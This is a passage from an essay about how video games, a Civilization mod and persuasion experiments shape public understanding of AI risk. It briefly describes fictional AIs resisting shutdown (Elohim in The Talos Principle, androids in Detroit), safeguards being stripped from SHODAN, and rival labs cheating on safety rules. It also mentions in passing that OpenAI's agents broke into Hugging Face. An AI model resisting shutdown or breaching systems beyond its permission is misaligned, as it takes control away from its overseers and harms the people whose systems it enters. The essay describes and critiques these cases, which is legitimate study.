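A game of *Intelligence Rising* takes four to five hours on average and usually has 8 to 12 players, so it can't reach a mass audience. In January 2018, CSER took a different approach and released a mod, or add-on, for *Civilization V*, a popular strategy game in which players lead a civilisation from ancient times into the future. Avin managed the project, and Shai Shapira developed the mod. In the ordinary game, one way to win is to launch a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. The mod replaces this with building a superintelligence.

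Research labs bring a player closer to that goal, but they also raise an "AI risk" counter that all the civilisations share. If the counter fills up, a rogue superintelligence appears and everyone loses. Safety labs keep the counter down. Players can build them in their own cities, pay smaller states to build them, and negotiate AI treaties with other civilisations. In The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod*, Avin calls investment in safety "in some sense altruistic". The player who builds a safety lab pays for all of it, but every civilisation benefits.

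Avin and his colleagues wanted to attract people to AI safety, but he told MIT Technology Review that they also wanted to test their own understanding of the risk in a rich simulated world. When he played the game, he was surprised that it was very hard for a civilisation caught between two aggressive neighbours to manage AI risk, because its resources went into fighting wars. Unlike the patterns in the table above, this difficulty came from the new rules interacting with the game's existing wars and economy. A closed group of testers gave the mod a mixed reception, according to the abstract of a talk by Avin reproduced in the Civic Tech Field Guide.

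A designer can make players feel race dynamics only by giving them a rival who might win. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* describes a game in which the reviewer was so far ahead of the other civilisations that there was no race. Military AI would have added a lot to the risk, but the reviewer didn't need it and could wait for safety centres without any disadvantage. The rules were the same as in a close game, but they didn't create the pressure they were meant to.

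The reviewer praised the game for letting players research AI long before they can research how to make it safe, as many safety advocates fear will happen in the real world. The main criticism was that the counter ends the game at exactly 800, when in reality nobody knows where the limit is.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the counter rises by 10 points a turn, so that it fills up in 80 turns. A player who needs 70 turns to win is completely safe. If there is instead no counter and each turn carries a 1 in 80 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 70 turns is 1 − (79/80)⁷⁰, or about 59%. The reviewer admitted that losing a long game at an unpredictable moment wouldn't be much fun, which is presumably why designers avoid it.

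The mod also does little to explain why a superintelligence would turn against its makers. The arguments are in the game's built-in encyclopedia, but the reviewer found them only after finishing the game and expected most players to miss them. A player could win by managing the counter well without learning anything about misalignment.

### A safer path and a rival who cheats

The browser game *The Choice Before Us* is quicker to play, and its rules include the alternative to a race. Its creator, who gives his name as Nick, made it for a Future of Life Institute contest about the institute's essay *Keep the Future Human*. According to *A browser game about AI safety*, he hoped people would share it with friends and relatives who had heard of alignment but didn't see why it mattered.

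The player runs a small AI lab, and a rival soon appears. The rival takes the lab's resources if the player builds too slowly, but everyone loses if the player builds too fast without working on alignment. Later, the player can support or oppose a safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down. By then, the world has come to depend on the lab's medicines, materials and climate technology, so stopping altogether would be hard. The player wins by building limited "tool AI" instead.

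The game's misbehaving interface makes players deal with control as well as competition. A lab that has beaten its rival may find that its own buttons no longer do what they should. *Intelligence Rising* mostly decides that kind of failure with a dice roll, so players learn that a system was unsafe but don't experience losing control of it.

*The Choice Before Us* portrays enforcement more optimistically than *Intelligence Rising* does. When the rival breaks the rules, somebody usually notices and acts. Teams in *Intelligence Rising* often cheat in secret, and the others may find out too late. This difference matters because, as the four-lab example shows, a fine that works when inspectors catch every cheat can fail when they catch half of them. Players of the browser game learn that rules could end a race, but not how anyone would check that a competitor was obeying them.

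The early comments on the game are too few to show whether it works. One player enjoyed realising that they had been unlocking the letters of AGI (artificial general intelligence) one at a time. Another, after about a minute of play, said they would be somewhat confused at first, and pointed out that *Universal Paperclips* at least had a single clear aim.

### Can a decreed disaster teach anything?

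One objection to all these games is that their designers assume what sceptics doubt when they write into the rules that unsafe AI ends the world. Mike Cook, who created the game-making AI Angelina, raised a version of this objection to the *Civilization* mod. In a blog post quoted in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), a MetaFilter discussion, he complains that the takeover "will always happen unless players avert it". He thought this mattered more because the mod carried the name of a famous university, which might lead players to treat its rules as expert findings.

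Avin answered the worry about spreading fear by saying that players see both the risk and "the range of tools at their disposal to mitigate it". That is true, and the counter poses no danger if nobody in the game builds AI labs. But this doesn't address Cook's objection, because the designers chose how well the tools work as well as how dangerous the AI is.

A better answer is that these games make two claims, that labs will race even if all of them would be better off going slowly and that racing would be disastrous, and the objection defeats only the second. Suppose that a fast lab in the earlier example adds 3 percentage points to the risk instead of 10. Going fast still has the higher payoff in every row, so the labs still race. But each ends up with 22 instead of the 23 it would get if all went slowly, a difference that barely justifies a treaty. Players can therefore learn from such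 a game how competition leads people to take risks they would rather avoid, but they need other evidence to judge how large those risks are.

Even the first claim depends on the example's assumption that a lab loses nothing in a disaster except its share of the prize. If every lab counted the disaster as a loss of 250, or two and a half times the prize, being careful would be the better choice in every row and there would be no race. Someone who believes that company leaders fear extinction that much could reasonably reject the lesson. Others might reply that leaders will underestimate the risk from their own lab or expect a rival to cause the disaster anyway.

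Designers could make these disagreements part of the game by letting players change the game's settings and play again. A player who made going fast less dangerous, or inspectors more effective, would see which results depended on which assumptions. Players can't easily see this when the settings are fixed.

### How to test what players understand

Researchers can find out what a game teaches by asking players the same questions before and after they play and grading the answers. The test of *IMAGINAITION*, the game about AI image generators from the previous section, is a useful model. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* describes the test, in which 30 adults played online in groups of three for six rounds.

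In each round, the players see an image and try to recreate it with the shortest prompt they can. They vote on whose result is closest, and whoever wrote the longest prompt loses a point. To save words, players have to guess what the AI will add by itself. They discover, for example, that "CEO" produces a middle-aged white man, and that "a horse riding an astronaut" produces an astronaut riding a horse. After each round, they see one another's prompts, discuss the results and can try new prompts. One player got a mother holding a baby from the single word "mother", and another wondered whether "father" would produce a baby too.

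Before and after playing, each person answered seven questions in their own words, such as how generative AI represents social and cultural elements in images. The researchers gave an accurate answer 1 point, an answer that showed no clear understanding 0, and a flawed answer −1. This is better than counting correct answers because the score drops when a player goes from "I don't know" to a confident mistake. Two researchers graded a tenth of the answers separately and agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.79), and one of them graded the rest.

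The share of accurate answers rose from 38.4% to 73.0%. It rose from 27.8% to 69.6% among self-described novices and from 46.2% to 75.4% among self-described experts. Experts kept a mistaken view in 19% of cases, compared with 13% for novices.

The study had no control group, so the improvement may have come from seeing the examples rather than from playing. Players also answered the second set of questions soon after the first, which may have helped them. Nobody tested what they remembered weeks later. A stronger study would give a second group the same examples in a short text and test both groups again after a month.

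The same method would work for a game about an AI race. Researchers could ask, "Two governments both want AI development to slow down. Why might they still fail to agree?" An accurate answer would be that neither can be sure the other will comply, and whichever slows down alone falls behind. A player who answered that one of the governments must secretly want a disaster would score −1, no matter how worried about AI the game had made them.

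## Machine minds in commercial story games

Many people encounter AI in shooters, puzzle games and adventures that aren't meant to teach them about it. *Horizon Zero Dawn*, an adventure game by the Dutch studio Guerrilla Games, sold more than 2.6 million copies in less than a month, according to Game Informer's *Afterwords* (2017). The free game *Universal Paperclips* has had fewer players in total. In the commercial games, AI is a character or the reason the world is in ruins, but players spend most of their time fighting, sneaking or solving puzzles. They learn about AI mainly from the plot, which the game's rules can contradict.

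Six well-known games give very different causes for disaster:

| Game | What goes wrong | What the player can do |
|---|---|---|
| *System Shock* (1994) | A company executive has the safeguards removed from SHODAN, the AI that runs a space station | Defeat SHODAN |
| *Deus Ex* (2000) | A secret group uses surveillance, AI and an engineered disease to seize power | Merge with an AI and rule, restore an older secret society, or destroy the world's communications |
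| *Portal* (2007) | GLaDOS, the AI that runs a laboratory, turns on the staff and keeps testing human subjects | Defeat GLaDOS |
| *The Talos Principle* (2014) | A virus from thawing permafrost wipes out humanity | Prove that a machine deserves to inherit the Earth |
| *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) | A company's self-copying war robots stop obeying orders | Stop another AI from reviving them a thousand years later |
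| *Detroit: Become Human* (2018) | A company sells androids that turn out to have feelings | Lead a peaceful or violent uprising, or help to crush it |

### Companies that build the threat

Companies and their executives are at fault in these games more often than in the films discussed earlier. In *System Shock*, the player's character is a hacker who removes the ethical limits of the AI SHODAN for a corrupt executive, in exchange for a brain implant and dropped charges. A disaster could plausibly start with someone disabling a safeguard for private gain. But SHODAN then decides it is a god and turns the crew into mutants and cyborgs. Like Skynet, it acquires a new goal when the plot needs one, and players never learn why an AI without limits would want to do these things.

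GLaDOS is closer to an indifferent AI, because it keeps testing people when the tests no longer serve anyone. The scientists attached a "morality core" to stop it from flooding the building with poison gas. In the final fight this core falls off, and the gas starts again once the player incinerates it. The scene illustrates a real worry that safety measures added late may change what a system does without changing what it is trying to do. But GLaDOS is also spiteful and very funny, and many players probably remember the jokes better.

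Games include both hostile and helpful AIs. *Artificial Intelligence in Video Games*, a short academic review, lists GLaDOS among the antagonists but also mentions helpful machines such as Rush from *Mega Man 3* and Claptrap from *Borderlands*.

*Deus Ex* deals most directly with political power. A secret group builds one of its AIs, Daedalus, to find terrorists. Daedalus classifies the group itself as terrorists and turns against it, applying its instructions more consistently than its makers wanted. It later becomes part of Helios, which proposes to merge with the player's character and govern the world. The player can accept, put a secret society back in charge, or cut the world's communications and bring on a new dark age. Players decide who should hold the power that AI makes possible, but voters don't hold it in any of the three endings.

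*Horizon Zero Dawn* gives the fullest account of a company's mistake. According to PlayStation's official plot summary, Ted Faro's company built war robots that copied themselves and consumed living matter for fuel. A glitch made one swarm ignore human commands, and there was no override. The robots destroyed all life on Earth by refuelling, without any hatred of people.

Digital Trends adds that a scientist in the story calculated that the swarm would consume all living matter within 15 months. If the amount consumed doubled every month, the robots would have eaten only about 3% after 10 months and half after 14. A government that waited for obvious damage would have had little time left.

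Digital Trends also says the robots became sentient and therefore wanted to survive, whereas PlayStation mentions only the glitch. This is just one retelling, but it shows how easily even someone who knows the plot in detail can attribute Skynet's motives to an indifferent machine.

Guerrilla's writers had trouble making the company's mistake the centre of the story. Narrative director John Gonzalez told Game Informer that mysteries such as the robots' origin were "tantalizing, but ultimately impersonal". The heroine, Aloy, therefore sets out to learn who her mother was, and uncovers Faro's mistake on the way. Her main enemy is HADES, part of the AI system that scientists built to restore life after the swarm. They designed HADES to wipe out life on the planet if the restoration failed, so that the system could start again. A signal of unknown origin then turned it into an independent AI,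 which recruits a cult and tries to reactivate the swarm. In the part of the story that players can influence, the threat comes more from a villain than from a company's decisions.

### Machines as victims and heirs

*Detroit: Become Human* shifts attention from whether people can control machines to whether they have any right to. In the Detroit of 2038, androids do housework and manual labour, ride at the back of the bus, and face destruction if they show signs of independence. The player controls three of them: Kara, who runs away to protect a child; Markus, who leads the uprising; and Connor, who hunts androids that disobey. The company that makes the androids and the workers who have lost their jobs also appear, but the main choice is between peaceful protest and violence.

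*Detroit* presents an android that resists shutdown as a person trying not to die, and the people whose job is to shut it down look like slave catchers. Players who have spent hours protecting Kara would reasonably want humans to give up control. But whether a machine can suffer and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. An AI could have both feelings that deserve respect and goals that would lead it to kill people, or it could have neither. Because the androids in *Detroit* want what people want, players get practice in thinking about whether machines can suffer but very little in thinking about whether they are dangerous.

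In *The Talos Principle*, the player is an AI in a simulated world, solving puzzles for a godlike voice called Elohim. Scientists set up the simulation before humanity died out, hoping to produce a successor with intelligence and free will. Elohim forbids the player to climb a tower, but an AI that obeys fails the test and has to start again. Disobedience is therefore the sign of success, whereas a developer worried about misalignment would take it as a reason to stop. Elohim also discourages the climb because success will end the simulation and Elohim with it. Elohim resists shutdown out of fear of death rather than to finish a task.

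In *The Talos Principle III's Writers On Generative AI*, Hilliard (2026) interviewed Jonas and Verena Kyratzes about the third Talos Principle game, due in 2027. Jonas Kyratzes said the series uses AI to discuss materialism, here the idea that consciousness has a physical basis. By the third game the machines live for billions of years and have spread to the stars, but they consider themselves human and have not become "some sort of giant machine god that rules everything". They even develop taste buds to enjoy food.

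It is an attractive future, but it largely assumes away the orthogonality thesis. The first game gives a partial reason to expect its AIs to have human values, since they learn from an archive of human knowledge.

### A threat that the player can beat

A commercial game has to be winnable, which complicates any story about a machine that people can't defeat. In *Horizon*, humanity had no hope of stopping a swarm of war robots. The armies of the old world fought only to gain time, while civilians who joined them believed scientists were preparing a secret weapon. Yet Aloy, who grew up hunting with a bow and spear, destroys several of the same robots. The plot makes this plausible, because she meets a few ancient machines and not the whole swarm. But players hear about the hopeless war in recordings, while they spend dozens of hours winning fights.

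Critics call this kind of clash ludonarrative dissonance, a term the game designer Clint Hocking coined in 2007. It is hard to avoid in games about AI, because good design gives players control even when the story is about losing it. Guerrilla's art director, Jan-Bart van Beek, told Game Informer that his team had to learn to trust the game's systems and "allow the player to be in control". He was talking about open landscapes, but a player who can choose weapons and approach any machine from any side will not feel that humanity is helpless.

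Saved games make the problem worse by removing irreversible loss. Suppose a player has a 10% chance of beating SHODAN on each attempt and reloads after each defeat. Even without improving, the player has a chance of 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, of winning within 22 attempts. Humanity would have one attempt, with a 90% chance of losing. The player's defeats also leave no trace in the story, which continues as though the hero had won on the first attempt. In *System Shock*, players can even convert the machines that turn dead crew members into cyborgs so that the machines revive the hero instead.

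*Detroit* makes loss matter more. If Kara or Markus dies, the story carries on without them, although the player can go back and replay an earlier chapter. *Horizon* solves this problem better by setting the catastrophe a thousand years before the game begins, so nothing the player does can rescue the people in the recordings. But players can't affect the causes either. They find out what Faro did, but they never sit in the kind of meeting where somebody might have stopped him, as players of *Intelligence Rising* do.

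### How players see AI weapons

The most relevant research concerns military games. In *Can Videogames Shape Public Understandings of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence?*, Franco and Qiao-Franco (2025) summarise their *Security Dialogue* study of 19 such games. The games include entries in the *Call of Duty* and *Ghost Recon* series, in which drones, tanks and robots choose and attack targets by themselves. In *Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare*, for example, swarms of drones attack Seoul in 2054.

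For six months, the researchers watched YouTube videos of people commenting aloud as they played. They also read fan wikis, Reddit forums, developers' press releases and articles in the gaming media. They analysed this material with actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats objects, such as a game's weapons, as shaping events alongside people.

They found that developers intended these weapons as warnings about a dystopian future, and that the stories present them as threats to humanity's existence. Many players first learned from a game how armies might use AI. Some realised that such weapons could make future wars deadlier, including wars that might reach their own homes. The games therefore seem to create awareness, and probably some concern.

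Few people would enjoy a game in which a drone killed them as easily as the story implies it could. Franco and Qiao-Franco observed that developers therefore make AI weapons less dangerous to fight. Players learn to destroy these weapons in large numbers, which weakens the warning about how lethal they are. They conclude that these games have limited influence because the fun that makes them popular restricts what they can convey.

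This is good evidence about what the games offer players and how some players react, but weaker evidence about what players believe afterwards. People who post videos of themselves are entertaining an audience, and joking while shooting down a drone doesn't mean they think real drones are harmless. *Experiencing the Call of Duty* (Pattison, 2025) explored how players interpret and reflect on that series' themes. An experiment could test players' beliefs about real weapons by giving two groups the same story, with weak drones for one group and deadly drones for the other, and then asking both how soldiers would fare against a real swarm.

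The problem is probably worse for superintelligence. Developers can give a drone poor aim and it is still recognisably a drone. A superintelligence's main advantage is that it plans better than people do, so one that lets a lone hacker fight through its space station deck by deck has lost the quality that made it dangerous. Players may then learn to see a superintelligence as a difficult final opponent.

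The finding about awareness may not carry over as well. Players who discover AI weapons in a game can then read about armies that are buying them, but nobody can yet show them a superintelligence. AI weapons can also be dangerous while doing exactly what their owners want, so learning about them doesn't require understanding misalignment. The study's argument also applies mainly to threats that the player fights. It applies less to the choice at the end of *Deus Ex* or the recordings in *Horizon*, because adjusting the enemies' aim can't soften those warnings.

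### A protest game of 2026

Reviewers in October 2026 described *Virtue and a Sledgehammer*, by the Spanish studio Deconstructeam and its partner Selkie Harbour, as a protest against AI. In *Virtue And A Sledgehammer Declares War On AI*, MacIntyre (2026) recounts how a woman called Nina keeps her dying mother alive by copying her brain into a machine. The technology spreads through their town, and Nina's sister, Pratelle, comes home with a sledgehammer to smash the servers and robots.

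The robots in *Virtue and a Sledgehammer* contain uploaded human minds rather than AI (Matt, 2026). Many don't fight back, some beg for their lives, and the player can spare the peaceful ones. But the game offers little to do except swing the hammer. Matt smashed as many robots as possible and expected most players to do the same. MacIntyre destroyed a church full of confused, childlike robots that held the minds of elderly neighbours, and concluded, "Robots, no matter how realistic, cannot be people."

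These machines have a stronger claim to be people than the androids in *Detroit*, since they have the memories of people who once lived. Two critics are too few to represent players, but their reactions suggest that someone angry at the technology industry may reject a plea for machine rights even when a game presents a good case for it.

They are mostly angry about present harms and the power of companies. MacIntyre objects to products such as ChatGPT and Claude entering homes and workplaces. Matt accuses Silicon Valley of building technology to control the world for a few people at the top. Mitha (2026), in *Virtue and a Sledgehammer and the fight to protect what's still human*, lists AI in schools, music and writing, along with falling literacy and pollution from data centres. The town in the game changes because a product spreads, and the premise involves no machine more intelligent than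 people. This is closer to the gradual loss of human power than to a takeover.

Some of this protest came from the critics' own expectations. Devolver Digital's page for *Virtue and a Sledgehammer* describes a story about no longer belonging in the place where you grew up. Aftermath's *What If A Rage Room Made You Feel Like A Jerk* quotes a similar description from the online shop Steam, "a game about family, traditions, and being a misfit". Pixels for Breakfast's *Virtue and a Sledgehammer is a brutal look at the messiness* describes expecting an anti-AI romp and instead finding a story about parental abuse and illness.

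Verena and Jonas Kyratzes, who wrote *The Talos Principle III*, have similar worries about the present. Verena told Hilliard that, under the current economic system, generative AI is "a plagiarism machine that makes people lose their jobs". Jonas blamed the job losses on the weakness of labour rather than the technology, and called claims that the singularity has arrived "largely ludicrous". Verena also compared current language models to a very clever version of her phone's autocorrect, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier.

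Studios still make games about hostile AI. In Capcom's *Pragmata*, released in April 2026, an astronaut and a friendly android try to escape a lunar station controlled by a hostile AI. The game had sold more than 2.5 million copies by late July, according to Alexis (2026), in *Capcom indique que Resident Evil Requiem a dépassé les 8 millions*.

Mitha's complaints are about schools and data centres, but she still feels the appeal of a fight: "Sometimes I wish generative AI was a guy I could fight." She also wishes a sledgehammer could destroy the whole system. She gives the threat a single body, as filmmakers often do, but she knows this is a substitution.

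## How a single story changes what people believe

Critics can describe how a film or game affected them, but they can't know what they would have believed without it. Experimenters get round this by giving some people a story and others something else, then comparing the groups. Many of these experiments have used stories about health and prejudice, and a few have used stories and articles about AI. The results suggest that one story can make people more worried about AI, but hardly anyone has tested whether it helps them understand the danger.

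### Absorption, characters, vividness and memory

The best-known explanation of how stories persuade is narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a blend of attention, mental imagery and emotion. An absorbed reader temporarily loses touch with part of the real world, including facts that contradict the story, and is less likely to argue with what the story implies. Events on the page can also feel like first-hand experience, and readers who care about a character may adopt the character's views.

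Green and Brock measured transportation, or absorption in a story, with 15 statements that readers rated from 1 to 7, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally". In three experiments, with 97, 69 and 274 participants, people read a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers agreed more with the beliefs the story implied and noticed fewer false notes in it. This could be because people are more absorbed by stories they already agree with. So in a fourth experiment, with 258 participants and a different story, Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people agreed less with the story.

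Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. Viewers who know that Skynet is invented may therefore still pick up beliefs from it. A story's strangeness may reduce its influence more than a fiction label does. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, cites work by Rapp and colleagues in which participants used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from a more ordinary one. If the same is true of stories about AI, the near future of *Her* should influence people more than Vinge's galaxy of godlike Powers.

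Audiences also identify with characters. *The effect of audience–character similarity on identification with narrative characters* defines identification as "a psychological merging between the self and a character". In a story about AI, the character viewers identify with strongly affects whether they side with the machine. A viewer who identifies with the astronaut in *2001* wants the computer shut down, while one who identifies with Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, wants her to escape.

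Vividness, or how easily people can picture an event, could matter too. A sick child in a named town is easier to picture than a "loss of control". Finally, people may remember what happened in a story but forget where they heard it. Someone who dismisses a claim because it came from a thriller may later remember the claim but forget why they dismissed it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and it implies that a story could become more persuasive with time.

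Some of these steps have weaker evidence than their popularity suggests. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure, immediately and after a delay. The stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The advantage shrank by about 0.002 for each extra day of delay. Oschatz and Marker treat that as close to zero, but over 60 days it would add up to 0.12, most of the advantage.

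Where researchers measured transportation, it also accounted for only about 0.01 of the stories' immediate advantage, while about 0.13 arose in other ways. These are rough estimates from a handful of studies. Green and Appel (2024) add that how absorbed people become depends on the person, the text and the situation, so the same film may absorb some viewers more than others.

### How large the effect is

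*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the largest meta-analysis of experiments on film, television and radio stories. It combines the results of 77 experiments with 24,380 participants in 12 countries, giving more weight to the more precise results. In the 63 experiments that compared a story with no message or an unrelated one, the story moved people, on average, 0.236 standard deviations in the direction it implied. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 59th percentile.

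The other 14 experiments compared a story with the same information in another form. The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Where the interval includes zero, the story may have made no difference.

| What researchers measured | Story against nothing or an unrelated message | Story against the same information in another form |
|---|---|---|
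| Beliefs | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Intentions | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
| Behaviour | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Priorities | 0.16 (−0.13 to 0.46) | No experiments |

An earlier meta-analysis found an effect in the same direction. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reported a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

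The row for beliefs matters most here because understanding a risk means having correct beliefs about it. Stories clearly change beliefs, but they seem to do so no better than a plain account of the same facts. Oschatz and Marker likewise found that stories had an immediate advantage of only 0.02 for beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of research on health messages, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 reviews and called the evidence comparing stories with statistics mixed.

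Stories may be better at making people feel at risk. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025) concludes that stories significantly raise people's perception of environmental risks. A film about AI could therefore raise concern more than it improves understanding, although none of these meta-analyses was about AI.

The studies also don't settle which medium works best. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Oschatz and Marker found a larger immediate advantage for print (0.23) than for audio and video (0.08), though the difference could be due to chance.

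The effects look smaller outside the laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues estimate an average effect of 0.32 in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, where people are freer to look at their phones or leave the room. The effects also seem to fade, since they declined in almost every study that measured them both early and late. Films made purely to entertain had about the same average effect as those made to educate (0.24 and 0.23), so a thriller with no intended message can still teach people something, true or false.

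The best argument for using stories may be that people choose to watch them. Suppose that 40 people in 100 would watch a film about AI and 5 in 100 would read an article, and that each shifts its audience's beliefs by 0.25 standard deviations. Averaged over all 100 people, the film shifts beliefs by 0.1 standard deviations and the article by about 0.01. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that stories have this advantage, but none of the experiments that compared stories with other messages let people decline to watch.

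Stories may also do little to make people see an issue as more important, but only four of the studies measured this. The lack of evidence matters for AI because few voters count it among their most important issues.

### One victim or a statistic

The identifiable victim effect is people's tendency to do more for one particular person in danger than for victims they know only as a number. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, describe a widespread belief that people will spend more to save identified victims than to save an equal number of statistical ones. They note that nobody had yet listed or tested the possible causes.

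Tabi Ward and colleagues looked for this effect in stories about harm from AI, for Ward's honours thesis. They used ChatGPT to draft short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one giving statistics on the scale of the problem. The team edited the two versions to match in length and tone. They recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

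Concern rose whichever story people read, but it rose significantly more when the story had an individual victim. Participants also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis, vividness accounted for the difference in concern. The most effective story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was hypothetical and set in the future, whereas the others came from news reports.

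Everyone in the experiment read a story about AI, so part of the general rise in concern may have come from answering the same questions twice. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between victims and statistics. But Ward and colleagues didn't vary vividness on its own, so something that tends to accompany it, such as sympathy, may explain the result. They also measured concern in a single session and did not ask participants to explain any of the risks.

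It isn't obvious how to apply the result to superintelligence, because human extinction hasn't happened and would kill everyone. If a novelist followed one family through the last days of *AI 2027*'s race ending, readers would probably worry more than they do when they read the scenario's few lines about the deaths of billions. But they would still need a separate explanation of why an AI would release the disease. The nerve agent story may not have explained why an AI would choose to do harm either, because people could misuse an AI to design a weapon even if the AI's own goals were harmless.

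### A robot film, two weeks later

Appel and colleagues tested a full-length film. They randomly assigned students to watch one of two films and analysed the answers of 56 of them, whose average age was 21. One group watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends the humanoid robot that looks after him. The other watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), in which journalists interview a man building a time machine. The films absorbed their audiences about equally, scoring 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7 for transportation.

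The students who saw the robot film said they had a clearer idea of what robots could do for elderly people. The difference was one point on a five-point scale immediately after the film and 0.97 points about 16 days later. But they were no more willing to use such a robot. The researchers emphasise an indirect route instead. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that the robots suited their principles, and students who felt that way were more willing to use one.

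That route is less impressive than it sounds. Feeling that care robots fit your principles is already close to being willing to use one, so it isn't surprising that the answers went together. The experiment also had fewer than 30 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, three times the average effect in Rahmani and colleagues' analysis.

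The lasting effect on clarity is better evidence, but it shows how confident students felt rather than how much they knew. They rated statements such as "I could name several chores" without being asked to name any. Someone who has just watched *The Terminator* might feel equally clear about AI, even two weeks later, and still be wrong about why a machine would resist shutdown.

The control film had nothing to do with robots, so a leaflet about robots might have worked as well as *Robot & Frank*. An earlier experiment by Mara and Appel, which Appel and colleagues cite, provides a little evidence that a story adds something. People who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. Both experiments made robots more familiar, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about dangerous technology might have a more negative effect.

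### Headlines and articles about catastrophe

The larger AI experiments used news and articles instead of fiction. Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

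Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines with opening lines about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

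The headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. The best evidence that these headlines distract from present harms came from the second experiment, in which people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants still thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

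This makes it unlikely that a few headlines crowd out people's other worries, but it doesn't show that governments and funders can attend to everything at once. A survey respondent can rate two dangers as serious, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

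*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts to test whether describing AI in human terms affects public perceptions, such as when writers refer to how models "think" rather than to "the mechanisms behind them". American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages taken from three published articles. Four groups read about either recommendation systems or the language models behind chatbots, described in either human or neutral terms. A fifth group read a "doomsday" packet of unedited extracts from articles about catastrophic risks and major social harm.

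After each article, participants took a short comprehension test. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right, which left 815 people, 97 of them in the doomsday group.

Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to people's opinions, but the doomsday packet changed them. Its readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence that tests could make AI systems safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about losing control of AI, the concern closest to the argument about superintelligence.

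The change in opinion about society is the more trustworthy of the two, because participants answered the same question before and after. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions the second time, always in the same order, so some of the shift in confidence could come from the new questions. They also compared the doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, not with a control group's.

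This experiment does not show that human-like machines in films are harmless. A sentence about how a model "thinks" humanises it far less than HAL's calm voice or Ava's face, and people see and hear such characters for hours. Repeated exposure over years, which Young and Carpenter studied, may also have a different effect from one reading session.

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* describes a smaller experiment, run soon after the launch of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers randomly assigned 170 Americans to read a brief article about either such networks or AI that serves people. Those who read about the networks saw AI as more of a threat to human existence, and most of the effect came from heavy users of AI. This doesn't fit the idea that such fears come from unfamiliarity with the technology.

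### When a real incident makes fiction credible

A real event can change how people judge a threat they had dismissed as science fiction. Engagious, a consultancy that tests political messages, held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

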